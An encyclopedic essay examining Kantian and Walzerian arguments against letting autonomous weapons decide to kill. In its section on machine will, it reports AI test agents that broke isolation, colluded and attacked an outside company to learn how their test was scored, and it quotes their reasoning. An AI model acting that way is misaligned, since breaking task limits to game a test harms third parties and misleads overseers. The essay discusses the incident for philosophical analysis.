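# Kantian and Walzerian arguments against letting machines decide to kill in war

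## The argument and its terms

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Since the 2000s philosophers, lawyers and soldiers have argued over whether armies may use such weapons against people. Many critics worry about malfunction, or about who would answer for a mistake. Others object that a human being must make any decision to kill in war, however well the machine works. They often draw on Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher of moral duty, and Michael Walzer (born 1935), an American political theorist who writes on the ethics of war.

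A commander might program a small armed aircraft to attack enemy soldiers inside a marked area, with no operator watching its camera. The aircraft detects four men with rifles at the edge of a wood. Three keep moving, but the fourth stops, lays his rifle on the ground and lifts one hand. He may be surrendering or signalling to the others. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and commits no hostile act. If the fourth man is surrendering, nobody may shoot him, but the other three remain lawful targets.

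The most obvious moral advantage a soldier might have over an autonomous weapon is the ability to recognise surrender. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, expected robots to struggle with this for perhaps several decades. The signs of surrender vary between armies and situations, so a robot would have to read the intention behind them and tell a real surrender from a feigned one. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, reports that machines can reliably recognise men laying down their arms and raising their hands, and that some existing weapons already have this ability. Wood also denies that attackers must read minds, since the law leaves it to the surrendering man to make himself clear. A single raised hand is ambiguous, but a programmer could have the weapon hold its fire in doubtful cases, as an officer would instruct a recruit to do.

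Sharper perception is therefore unlikely to be the relevant difference between a soldier and the weapon. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, argues that a soldier can spare a man he is entitled to kill, out of pity or mercy, whereas the weapon will carry out its programming once it has picked a target. A soldier can also grasp what it means for the man at the wood's edge to die, regret the shot afterwards and explain himself to a court. Each of these abilities is some writer's reason why the choice must stay with a human being.

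### The four premises

Behind these different answers lies a common form of reasoning, the four-premise argument:

1. Only a moral agent may decide to kill in war.
2. Moral agency takes a certain capacity, such as judgement, consciousness or remorse.
3. Machines lack that capacity.
4. Using an autonomous weapon hands the decision to kill to a machine.

If all four premises are true, using an autonomous weapon to kill in war is wrong. In this argument, a moral agent is a being, such as an adult soldier, that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn child is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. The four men in the valley are both, and the argument depends on whether the thing that attacks them must also be a moral agent.

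Any one of the four premises can be false while the other three are true. Premise 1, that only a moral agent may decide to kill, is false if the permission to kill depends on the person killed. Leveringhaus describes a tradition in which it depends on whether the target has become liable to attack by posing an unjust threat. On that view, an attacker whom nobody could hold responsible might still kill permissibly. In an older tradition, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, the permission depends instead on the killer's intentions, and premise 1 fits that tradition much better.

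Premise 2 ties moral agency to a particular capacity, so its strength depends on which capacity a writer chooses. A soldier who never feels remorse, for example, may still know the rules, follow them and face a court martial when he breaks them. If he counts as a moral agent, remorse is not a condition of agency, and a machine's lack of remorse does not settle whether it may decide to kill. The same test might not rule out judgement as a condition of agency.

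Premise 3 is a claim about machines, and it would be false of a weapon imagined in *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons. The weapon debates the merits of its actions and seems to have free will, and *Warfare* questions why anyone but the machine should then answer for what it did. The entry adds that no such weapon exists. If somebody built one, the argument would give no reason against letting it decide.

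Wood disputes premise 4. He writes that an autonomous weapon is not an agent and cannot act, and that it only executes processes on behalf of the people who deploy it, as a guided missile follows its programming. If so, the commander who launches the weapon, not the weapon itself, has made the decision to kill. Sparrow, who thinks autonomous weapons disrespect the enemy's humanity, grants in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the strongest form of his objection requires us to regard the robot itself as doing the killing.

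Premises 3 and 4 are also in tension, because a critic has to maintain that the machine is not enough of an agent to be entitled to decide, yet has decided. The critic can resolve this by using "decide" in a thin sense. Leveringhaus separates the commander's choice to send a weapon against enemy soldiers from the "micro-choice" of this soldier over that one. In the valley, a human being decided that enemy soldiers would die, but nobody considered the man with his hand in the air. It is harder to say whether that omission is morally serious than whether the machine has a mind.

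### Which weapons count

Wood points out that the definition of an autonomous weapon includes the close-in guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles, as well as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Many such weapons aim at equipment. The four-premise argument can still apply to them, because an autonomous weapon that targets tanks will also kill their crews, but the argument is easiest to state for weapons that select human beings.

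Lawyers and engineers classify weapons by the operator's role. With an in-the-loop system, a person decides on each attack as it happens. An on-the-loop system can attack by itself while an operator stands ready to override it, and an out-of-the-loop system needs no operator after launch. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Warfare* gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. The commander can switch it off, but it still counts as an autonomous weapon because it selects its targets and fires on them.

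A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot, even on another continent, chooses the target and fires. Remotely controlled ground robots fall outside it for the same reason, including those used in a Ukrainian operation that, by Ukraine's account, captured more than 250 Russian soldiers (Walsroder Zeitung, *Ukraine-Krieg*, 2026). Fighting from a distance may still be morally troubling in other ways.

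Software that only recommends targets also falls outside it. Such a program might rank buildings by the likelihood that they hold weapons and leave an officer to approve or reject each strike. *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War*, an essay from the Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington, accepts such "assistance" but rejects "authorization", where the machine's output is enough to fire the weapon. This distinction is less firm in practice. Leveringhaus concedes that an operator's real chance of overriding a weapon may be vanishingly small, and an officer who approves recommendations every few seconds is in a similar position.

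Governments also still have not agreed on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force". According to the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, this wording permits the use of autonomous weapons. A human judgement about when and where to launch may be "appropriate" under the policy even if the machine chooses the victim.

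### Agency and accuracy

Much of the public debate concerns whether autonomous weapons can obey the rules on conduct within a war, known as *jus in bello*. These are separate from the rules on going to war. For example, neither side may shoot prisoners, regardless of which side started the fighting. Two of the *jus in bello* rules matter most here.

- Discrimination, which the treaties call distinction, allows attacks on combatants and never on civilians. A pilot may bomb an occupied barracks but may not aim at a market.
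- Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Levelling a full apartment block to kill one sniper would break it.

Wood gives an example in which both rules apply. An enemy command centre stands in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, mostly cleaners and secretaries. Wood supposes that its military importance would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small autonomous drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and in fact must, because the law requires him to keep civilian deaths as low as he can.

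A supporter of the four-premise argument can accept every number in this example and still object. The person who used the bomb chose to destroy the building knowing who was in it, whereas the person who used the drone chose the building and left a process to settle which of the cleaners would die. The supporter objects to how those victims were selected, which a lower death count does not change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes this position as the view that taking human life requires human moral agency, whatever the outcome. It contrasts this with the view that restricting autonomous weapons is itself a moral problem if they would kill fewer innocent people.

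At the *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024), an event of the International Committee of the Red Cross, one speaker distinguished two worries that are easy to confuse because both express the same unease. "The Inadequate Machine" is the worry that machines know too little to be accurate, and "The Missing Human" is the worry that people have no part in the decision. Better sensors are relevant only to the first worry. Leveringhaus therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, a weapon that identifies its targets correctly, and asks what might still be wrong with it. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, admit that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a combatant is killed by a machine or by another combatant.

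How accurate a weapon must be still depends partly on moral theory. Sparrow sets out three standards for recognising surrender: the actual record of human soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. People who value the rules of war for the suffering they prevent should accept the first standard, since a machine that matches or beats the human record makes war no worse. Sparrow argues that Kantians should require at least the second, because a surrendering person is owed no less when facing a robot than when facing a human soldier. A Kantian can therefore object that a weapon is too inaccurate, without appealing to moral agency, even when a rival theory would accept it.

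### Objections that expire and objections that do not

Premise 3 supports different conclusions depending on whether a capacity is missing only from current weapons or impossible for any machine. If only current weapons lack it, the objection justifies restrictions, further testing or a moratorium with a review date, and it lapses when engineers supply the capacity. The objection supports a permanent ban only if no machine could ever have the capacity.

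The objection that machines cannot recognise surrender is contingent, and it has weakened as machines have improved. Sparrow wrote that if human beings can recognise surrender, a sufficiently sophisticated machine could in theory do so too. According to Wood, machines now recognise the standard gestures, and the remaining difficulty is with ambiguous and feigned surrenders. It is harder to tell whether objections about a machine's inner life apply only to current machines. Saying that a present-day targeting program feels no remorse only describes that program, but anyone who claims that no machine could feel remorse must defend a theory of remorse against rival theories under which a machine might qualify.

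Purves and colleagues wanted objections to autonomous weapons that would not depend on the state of technology and would not also condemn driverless cars, according to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a commentary on their paper. The second requirement is fair, because a driverless car may also have to "choose" whom to hit. Premise 1 excludes such cars only because it is limited to killing in war, so its defenders need to explain why war, or intended killing, makes a difference.

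These distinctions matter to current treaty talks. In November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, ended in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate new law. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to American and Russian opposition. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). If this process ever produces a prohibition, its drafters will have to choose between a permanent rule and one that must be reviewed, and a contingent objection gives them no reason to choose a permanent one.

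Even a permanent objection may not be enough to justify an absolute ban. Leveringhaus believes that something is always lost when a machine replaces a human being at the moment of attack, because nobody can then reconsider, but that saving enough lives could outweigh this loss. A critic who wants a ban without exceptions must also show that no number of lives saved could justify the weapon, and much of the support for that claim comes from the appeal to Kant.

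### Why Kant and Walzer

Kant used the word "autonomy" for the capacity of persons to give themselves the moral law and act on it. He derived the dignity of persons from this capacity, and held that nobody may treat them merely as a means to an end. Autonomy in this sense is unrelated to a machine's ability to run without supervision.

Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived just war theory for modern readers. It separates the justice of going to war from the justice of how the war is fought. Walzer argues that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers but may not aim at civilians. He allows an exception only in a "supreme emergency", when a political community faces imminent catastrophe, and he thought Britain was in one when it first bombed German cities. He reasons from historical cases and from the judgements that soldiers and civilians make about them.

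Kant offers an account of what a moral agent is and what people owe one another, but little guidance for a soldier deciding whether to shoot. Walzer provides such guidance without a comparable theory of agency, and writers on war often combine the two. For example, Walzer allows attacks that will foreseeably kill some civilians, provided that the attacker does not intend their deaths and meets further conditions, and Leveringhaus sets out a Kantian explanation of why intention should matter. Someone who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender uses their deaths for his purpose. Someone who bombs an arms factory does not use the deaths of people living nearby, because he would achieve his purpose just as well if their houses were empty.

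People who draw opposite conclusions about policy appeal to Kant and Walzer. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) relies on Walzer to argue that commanders must carry the moral burden of justified killing themselves, but rejects a general prohibition of military AI in the same chapter. MacIntosh (2017) defends automating the application of law, including in war, but draws on Kant to argue that robots would still need to be able to set their own ends and care about achieving them before they could share fully in law and morality.

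## Kant on what makes someone a moral agent

Premise 2 of the four-premise argument ties moral agency to some capacity, which Kant identifies as autonomy. He developed the idea in three books. The *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) sets out the supreme principle of morality, the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) defends human freedom, and the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) works out particular rights and duties. Kant mentions machines only in passing, but his account of persons is detailed enough for later writers to apply it to machines.

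### Maxims and the universal-law test

Kant held that only a rational being can act on its own idea of a law, and he called this capacity the will. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it. A person's maxim is the principle he acts on, which states what he will do and for what end. Two soldiers who each carry a wounded prisoner to an aid station appear to do the same thing, but their maxims differ if one wants his prisoner alive for questioning and the other thinks he owes help to someone helpless.

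Kant's test for maxims is the first version of his "categorical imperative", a command that holds whatever a person wants. Someone considering an act states his maxim and imagines a world in which everybody acts on it as if by a law of nature. He checks whether he could still carry out his plan in that world, and whether he could will such a world to exist. If either answer is no, he must drop the maxim. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get his loan.

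Feigned surrender fails in the same way. Suppose a soldier adopts this maxim: "When I am losing a fight, I will raise my hands as if to surrender, so that the enemy lowers his guard and I can shoot him." If every losing soldier did this, no enemy would trust raised hands enough to lower his guard, and the plan would not work. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant similarly argued that states at war must not use assassins or break the terms of a surrender, because such acts would make trust impossible in a later peace.

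The test gives a less satisfying result for a soldier who shoots prisoners whenever guarding them would slow his unit down. A world in which nobody takes prisoners is conceivable, so if the maxim fails, it is only because a soldier who might need to surrender himself cannot will that world. Benossi and Bernecker explain in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* (2024) that Kant derives strict duties from maxims that nobody can conceive as universal laws, and looser duties from maxims that people can conceive but not will. The duty to spare prisoners ought to be strict, so Kantians tend to support it with another version of the categorical imperative, which forbids treating people merely as means.

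Whether a maxim passes the universal law test also depends on how a person describes it. Benossi and Bernecker say that killing cannot become a universal law because no human beings would be left. But few soldiers act on the maxim of killing people in general, and "I will kill soldiers who are invading my country" could be a universal law without wiping out humanity. Deciding which details belong in the maxim takes what Kant calls the power of judgement, which the test itself does not supply.

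### Self-legislation, freedom and imputation

A soldier might refrain from feigning surrender only because he fears a court martial. Kant would say that his will is heteronomous, meaning that something other than reason, in this case fear, directs it. The soldier acts autonomously if he refrains because he sees that the maxim of feigning surrender could not be a law for everyone. His will is then, in Kant's phrase, "a law to itself". Kant did not think that each person could invent a private morality, because he held that reason gives everyone the same law. Benossi and Bernecker adopt a reading by Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek on which people are the source of the moral law's authority over them but not of its content.

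Outward behaviour therefore does not reveal whether someone acted autonomously. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price because cheating would be bad for business. The shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty, but not from duty. Kant adds that people cannot be certain even of their own motives, since they may have acted from self-love when they believe they acted from duty.

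Acting from duty requires freedom. In the *Groundwork* Kant argued that a being that can act only under the idea of freedom really is free for practical purposes. A soldier deciding whether to fire has to regard the choice as his own. He cannot treat it as already settled by his brain and wait to see what it will be. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* Kant argued from morality to freedom instead. He imagined a man whose prince threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. Kant called this awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason" and did not try to prove it from anything else.

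In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant connects freedom with accountability. He defines a person as a subject whose actions can be imputed to him, which means that others can regard him as the author of those actions and hold him accountable for them. A thing is anything to which no action can be imputed. A court can try a soldier but not his rifle, because the rifle did not originate the shot. Kantians who say that an autonomous weapon is not a moral agent mean that it is a thing in this sense, as the rifle is.

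### A law for all rational beings

Kant did not make being human a condition of moral agency. He wrote in the *Groundwork* that the command not to lie does not hold for human beings alone, and he insisted that moral concepts must be valid for every rational being. He counted God and angels as rational beings, and in an early work he speculated about the inhabitants of other planets. Human beings experience the moral law as a command because their desires often conflict with it. God has what Kant called a holy will, which always agrees with the law and so needs no commands.

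The *Metaphysics of Morals* does say that people have duties only to human beings, themselves included. Benossi and Bernecker trace this restriction to Kant's view that human beings are the only rational beings anyone meets in experience. If so, the restriction reflects what Kant believed the world contained. People could meet a rational machine in experience, though they could not meet an angel.

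Some philosophers go further and find in Kant a theory of mind that could apply to machines. Tobias Schlicht reviews the debate in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Kant denied that anyone can know what the mind ultimately consists of. Andrew Brook reads this neutrality as an early form of functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does and could therefore exist in different materials. Schlicht doubts this reading because Kant attributed "spontaneity" to the understanding, meaning that it is active in its own right, which is hard to reconcile with a physical mechanism. Henry Allison also objects that information processing alone would lack the self-awareness that Kant thought essential to cognition. Kant may therefore give a reason to exclude machines because they are mechanisms, but not because they are made of silicon.

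### The freedom of a turnspit

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant attacked philosophers who called an action free as long as its causes lay inside the agent, a view he thought a "wretched subterfuge". Such freedom, he said, would be no better than that of a turnspit, a clockwork device for roasting meat, which also moves by itself once somebody has wound it up. He applied the same objection to a mechanism driven by thoughts instead of springs. In this sense, a drone whose software compares sensor readings before firing would be a turnspit, and so would a far more sophisticated system if earlier events determined everything it did and it was nothing more than a mechanism.

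Taken alone, the remark would also exclude human beings. Kant believed that human actions, as events in time, follow from earlier causes as strictly as anything else in nature. He wrote that anyone who knew a man's character and circumstances completely could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse. He avoided concluding that people are no freer than a turnspit by distinguishing things as they appear from things as they are in themselves. The soldier's training and fear help cause his shot, but the soldier as he is in himself may still be its free author.

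It is hard to see why a machine could not have the same double nature. Kant held that nobody can know things in themselves, so he could not claim to know that a machine in itself lacks freedom. For humans, he relied on the fact of reason, which each person discovers from the inside. Nobody directly observes it in a machine or in another soldier, but people attribute it to the soldier because he resembles them and holds himself to account. The turnspit remark shows that inner causes are not enough for freedom, but it gives no test for which creatures with inner causes have something more.

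Benossi and Bernecker argue that a robot's origin prevents it from being a moral agent. Whether engineers write its rules or it learns them from data, they say, the law it follows comes from what Kant called an "alien hand". But Kant used this phrase about human beings, when he considered whether they could be free if God had created them. He concluded that they could, because God creates people as they are in themselves and does not cause their particular acts in time. Engineers do shape robots in time, but parents and teachers also shape children in time, and this doesn't prevent children from becoming moral agents.

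In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant admits that nobody can conceive how a physical process could produce a free being, yet he holds that parents must treat their child as one. He infers from the child's freedom that it cannot be a product that its parents may destroy as their property. He does not argue that a thing is unfree because someone made it, although a critic of machine agency can read the passage as ruling out manufactured persons.

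Philosophers who reject Kant's view of freedom can more easily accept that a deterministic machine might be responsible for its actions. Benossi and Bernecker recount an example by Harry Frankfurt in which Black wants Jones to kill Smith and has a device that will control Jones's brain if Jones hesitates. Jones kills Smith on his own initiative, so Black never uses the device. Many philosophers hold Jones responsible although he could not have avoided killing Smith. Benossi and Bernecker infer that robots might be responsible even without free will. Kant could not accept this inference, because he held that responsibility requires freedom.

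### Human will and machine will

Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, uses Kant to argue that machines, including autonomous weapons, are not moral agents. She attributes four features to Kant's rational agent:

- It can understand and reason.
- It can set universal moral rules and be subject to them.
- It engages in practical reasoning, through which it sets itself moral ends.
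- It can reflect on itself and deliberate between options before acting.

Ulgen allows that a learning system may have a limited "machine will", since it chooses by rules it has learned from experience. Weapons in a swarm, for instance, might develop a shared code to avoid collisions. She thinks this imitates the outer side of autonomy, because the code governs only how machines deal with one another. A human will develops through character and experience, can respond to situations that no rule covers, and involves ideas of freedom and dignity that mean nothing to a machine. She adds that moral dilemmas do not burden a machine, so its decisions lack reflection.

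Ulgen's most easily checked claim, made in 2017, is that a human being can question the rules or go against them but a machine cannot, "except in circumstances of malfunction and mis-programming". AI systems have since departed from their instructions on a large scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, on computer security exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR examined the agents' written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

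Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, and METR found none that mistook it for an intended part of the task. Some wondered whether taking part was ethical. Most went on anyway. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another judged the activity malicious and did not take part. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation, and the other agent dropped the idea.

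Ulgen's claim is false as a prediction about what machines do. These agents represented a rule to themselves, considered reasons for and against following it, and in most cases broke it. Ulgen could call every departure from instructions a malfunction, but then no behaviour could count against her claim, and an officer could say the same of a soldier who refuses an order. Benossi and Bernecker's similar suggestion that robots follow rules "blindly" fits a simple targeting program much better than it fits these agents.

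Breaking a rule is still not autonomy in Kant's sense. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant denied that freedom is the ability to choose for or against the moral law, and he called the possibility of departing from it an incapacity. Most of the agents wanted information about how the test was scored to get a pass. Their maxim was roughly: "When I cannot pass a test honestly, I will break into other people's computers to learn how to make it record a pass." If everyone who took tests did this, a recorded pass would prove nothing and not be worth obtaining. The agents set aside one instruction to pursue another goal, which is heteronomy.

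That does not show that the agents lack autonomy either. A student who cheats also acts heteronomously, but Kant would still hold him responsible because he has the capacity to do better. Ulgen herself says that Kant's account depends on the capacity for rational conduct, not its exercise. The agent that stayed out is a more promising case than those that attacked, but developers train such systems to avoid malicious acts, so it may not have refused from duty, just as the shopkeeper gives honest change because it is good for business. Kant does not think we can settle this question from behaviour even for people.

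An essay in TIME, written soon after chatbots became popular, concluded from Kant that people need not worry about machines making their own decisions instead of following their creators' instructions. The essay confuses Kant's idea of freedom with the ability to disobey. Hugging Face suffered an attack that nobody had ordered, whether or not the attackers had a will in Kant's sense.

### Acting autonomously and having autonomy

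Engineers use "autonomous" for something much more modest than self-legislation. Benossi and Bernecker explain that engineers call a robot autonomous when it can use what it perceives and does not depend entirely on built-in knowledge. Critics can therefore deny that an autonomous weapon is a moral agent without contradicting the engineers.

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, separates acting autonomously from having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously when nobody oversees its decisions, although those decisions still come from a framework people gave it. Machine learning makes the framework more flexible, and the weapon may find solutions its programmers never considered, but Bellaby still regards the weapon as an extension of its operators. Having autonomy means ruling oneself. A soldier can always refuse an order, even if he may seem as limited as the weapon,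 and Bellaby points out that military discipline is not part of his constitution in the way that code is part of the machine's.

For Bellaby, a machine with autonomy would have to be able to re-examine and rewrite every assumption it started with, including the value of human life and its own methods of reasoning. It would also have to be able to question whatever standard it used to do this, and then the standard it used for that, without end. Bellaby concludes that such a weapon would be useless to an army, because it might weigh the deaths on both sides equally and decide that killing its owners would do the least harm.

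Bellaby takes his definition of autonomy from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and it differs somewhat from Kant's. If it requires questioning everything from no starting point, no human being meets it. Kant does not require this, because he thinks reason supplies one law that a rational being cannot argue its way out of. A weapon that was autonomous in Kant's sense would be unreliable in a narrower way than Bellaby fears. It would refuse an order to shoot prisoners, as a good soldier should, but it would not rewrite its morality halfway through a mission. An army might still dislike having to persuade such a weapon that an order was lawful.

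### Attempts to describe a Kantian machine

The universal-law test looks like something a computer could run. *Deontological Machine Ethics*, a 2005 conference paper, describes a machine that would check a maxim for consistency and then classify the proposed act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three ways such a test might work. The first is mere consistency, where the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts. The second is commonsense reasoning, where new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. The third is coherency, where the machine's deliberation resembles revising a set of beliefs.

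Feigned surrender shows why consistency alone is unlikely to be enough. The sentence "every losing soldier pretends to surrender in order to deceive the enemy" contains no logical contradiction. The machine can find one only if it also knows that people stop believing a signal once everyone abuses it. The 2005 paper proposed adding "buttressing" rules to supply such knowledge. Commonsense reasoning would help the machine apply the result. For example, if a man with raised hands suddenly reaches for his rifle, the machine must withdraw its conclusion that he has surrendered. On the third approach, the machine would check whether a new maxim fits the ones it already accepts. It might then have to give up an older maxim, as a person gives up an old belief that conflicts with new evidence.

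Later projects are more ambitious. McDonald (2023) examines a proposal by Kim, Hooker and Donaldson to express Kantian principles in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Their machine would follow principles of universalisation and autonomy, together with a utilitarian principle. Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, report that several writers have inferred from such work that, because programmers can formalise the categorical imperative, a machine running the program could become a Kantian moral agent. The inference is weak even if the formalisation succeeds. A program that sorts maxims correctly does the same job as a good handbook of military law, but faster. Kant's agent also gives up a forbidden maxim because it is forbidden, whereas a program can sort maxims without having any of its own.

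Ryan Tonkens raised a different objection in 2009, which White sets out and tries to answer in *Autonomous Reboot*. Tonkens argued that people who want ethical machines want machines that never do wrong. Programmers would achieve this by fixing every action through rules, which would leave the machine without free will and make the project "anti-Kantian". His example is a military robot that could not hold its fire after receiving sound orders to shoot. He thought a truly Kantian machine would have to be free enough to act immorally at times.

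If engineers did build such a machine, Tonkens argued, they would violate the categorical imperative, because they would be creating a person merely as a means to their own purposes. The machine would deserve respect and rights like those of human beings, which he assumed its makers would not want to grant.

The first part of this argument overstates what Kant requires. A holy will never acts immorally, and Kant did not think this made it less rational or less free. Perfect reliability is therefore compatible with Kantian morality if it comes from the agent's own reason and not from rules imposed by someone else. Benossi and Bernecker doubt that a robot could have a holy will, partly because its rules can conflict, as when a driverless car must weigh its passengers' comfort against somebody's life. They conclude that a robot would have to resemble a human agent, and would then also need moral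 feelings such as respect for the moral law, which motivates agents to follow the law when they are tempted to ignore it.

White rejects the second part. He argues that engineers would be morally required to create fully autonomous machines, and that other people would be obliged to accept them as members of the moral community. He does not extend this acceptance to weapons. He thinks nothing could be further from Kantian ethics than mechanical slaughter, since Kant's goal was perpetual peace.

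Benossi and Bernecker consider whether people may deliberately keep robots from becoming moral agents. They expect the question to matter because people could not simply assign dangerous work to a robot with rights, which would make it less useful. Kant held that people must not obstruct children's moral development, and some Kantians extend moral concern to animals, which have preferences of their own and share part of what makes human reason possible. Benossi and Bernecker argue that robots lack even these traits, because any desires they displayed would result from human programming. They then apply the universal-law test and argue that people can will a world in which they prevent robots from becoming moral persons, but not one in which they prevent one another from doing so. They conclude that preventing robots from becoming moral agents is permissible as long as it is consistent with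 respect for human life and its rational nature.

This conclusion depends on the earlier claim that robots cannot be rational agents, so that stopping their development wrongs nobody. If a robot did have the beginnings of practical reason, stopping its development would look much more like stunting a child, and the universal-law test would also have to take the robot's will into account.

A weapon without autonomy in Kant's sense fails premise 2, so a critic who accepts the other premises will say that it may not decide to kill. If a weapon did have such autonomy, it would pass, but an army could not rightly buy it, send it to certain destruction or scrap it after the war, as armies do with equipment. Kant objected to standing armies on similar grounds in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, because paying men to kill or be killed seemed to use them as mere machines and tools in the hands of the state.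 He accepted citizens who voluntarily train to defend themselves and their country, but a machine designed to want to fight would be hard to count as a volunteer.

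## Walzer on what soldiers owe one another and civilians

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) starts from wars in which modern states use soldiers as "human instruments", much as Kant feared. He asks what these soldiers may do to one another and to civilians. He assumes throughout that the fighters are human, so anyone who applies his theory to autonomous weapons has to work out which parts depend on that assumption.

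### The war convention

Walzer's "war convention" is the set of norms by which people judge how soldiers fight. It includes customs, professional codes, treaties, religious and philosophical principles, and bargains between enemies. He looks for it in what people say about war more than in what armies do. Friends often treat each other badly, but their complaints and excuses reveal what they think friendship requires. Similarly, a general who has prisoners shot and then denies it shows that he knows the rule against killing prisoners.

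Some rules in the convention govern when and how soldiers may kill. Walzer gives the example of tribes that fought with unfeathered arrows, which fly badly and are easy to dodge. The first warrior to add feathers deserves blame for breaking the agreement. But the man he hits was liable to be killed anyway, and the tribes could agree to allow feathers without violating any basic moral principle. Other rules govern whom soldiers may kill, and protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded. Walzer thinks these rules are closer to universal ideas of right and wrong. He expects new technology to change the rules about methods, but not the general structure of the rules about victims.

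A rule that only a human may choose which enemy soldier to kill seems to be a rule about methods. Walzer welcomes any such rule if it reduces soldiers' suffering, but under his classification armies could abandon it, just as the tribes could abandon unfeathered arrows. A critic who wants to base a permanent ban on Walzer therefore has to show that letting a machine choose the target violates the target's rights, as shooting a prisoner violates the prisoner's.

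### Why soldiers may kill one another

Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill and the same duties, even if only one side's cause is just. He calls this the moral equality of soldiers. One of his examples is the German general Erwin Rommel, who burned Hitler's October 1942 order to kill all enemy soldiers found behind German lines. People blame Hitler for the war but judge Rommel by how he fought it, and they still praise him for burning the order. Walzer points out that this praise would be very odd if everything Rommel did in the war was already murder, since nobody honours a man who breaks into a house and kills only some of the family.

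Ordinary soldiers have little control over the wars they fight. The state conscripts or persuades them, often when they are very young, and they can rarely find out whether its cause is just. But a soldier ordered to shoot a prisoner usually has a choice, and Walzer does not accept superior orders as a defence for the killing.

Soldiers may also be killed, although they have committed no crime. Walzer thinks everyone starts with a right not to be attacked and can lose it only through some act of their own. A soldier loses it by allowing himself to be made into a dangerous man, even if he had few alternatives. He lacks the right for as long as he is in the army, so an enemy may shoot him even while he is taking a bath, though some soldiers have declined to shoot in such cases. Workers in a tank factory lose part of their immunity. An enemy may attack them at work, if military necessity requires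 it, but not at home. Workers who process food for the army keep all of their immunity, because soldiers would need to eat in peacetime too.

An autonomous weapon does not fit this account of a soldier. Nobody conscripts it, it has no right to life to lose, and punishing it for shooting a prisoner would be pointless. Walzer writes that soldiers are entitled to kill men "whom we know to be victims", and that this entitlement would be hard to understand if the killers were not victims too. A machine is nobody's victim, so it could not have a soldier's right to kill on these grounds. But a rifle does not have that right either, and a soldier may still use one. Walzer's theory gives a good reason not to count the weapon as a soldier, but it leaves open whether a soldier may use it to exercise his own right.

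### Double intention

Civilians keep their immunity, yet almost any battle near a town will kill some of them. Catholic theologians in the Middle Ages developed the principle of double effect for such cases. As Walzer states it, a soldier may do something that he expects will kill civilians if four conditions hold:

1. The act is a legitimate act of war.
2. Its direct effect is acceptable, such as the destruction of military supplies.
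3. The soldier intends only that effect, and the civilian deaths are neither his goal nor his means to it.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the deaths.

Walzer thinks these conditions are too easy to meet. He explains why with an incident from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War. Richards was clearing cellars in a French village where German soldiers might be hiding. It was safer for the soldiers to throw bombs in first and look afterwards, but because some cellars held civilians, he and another man shouted down into one of them twice. They heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out and came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer.

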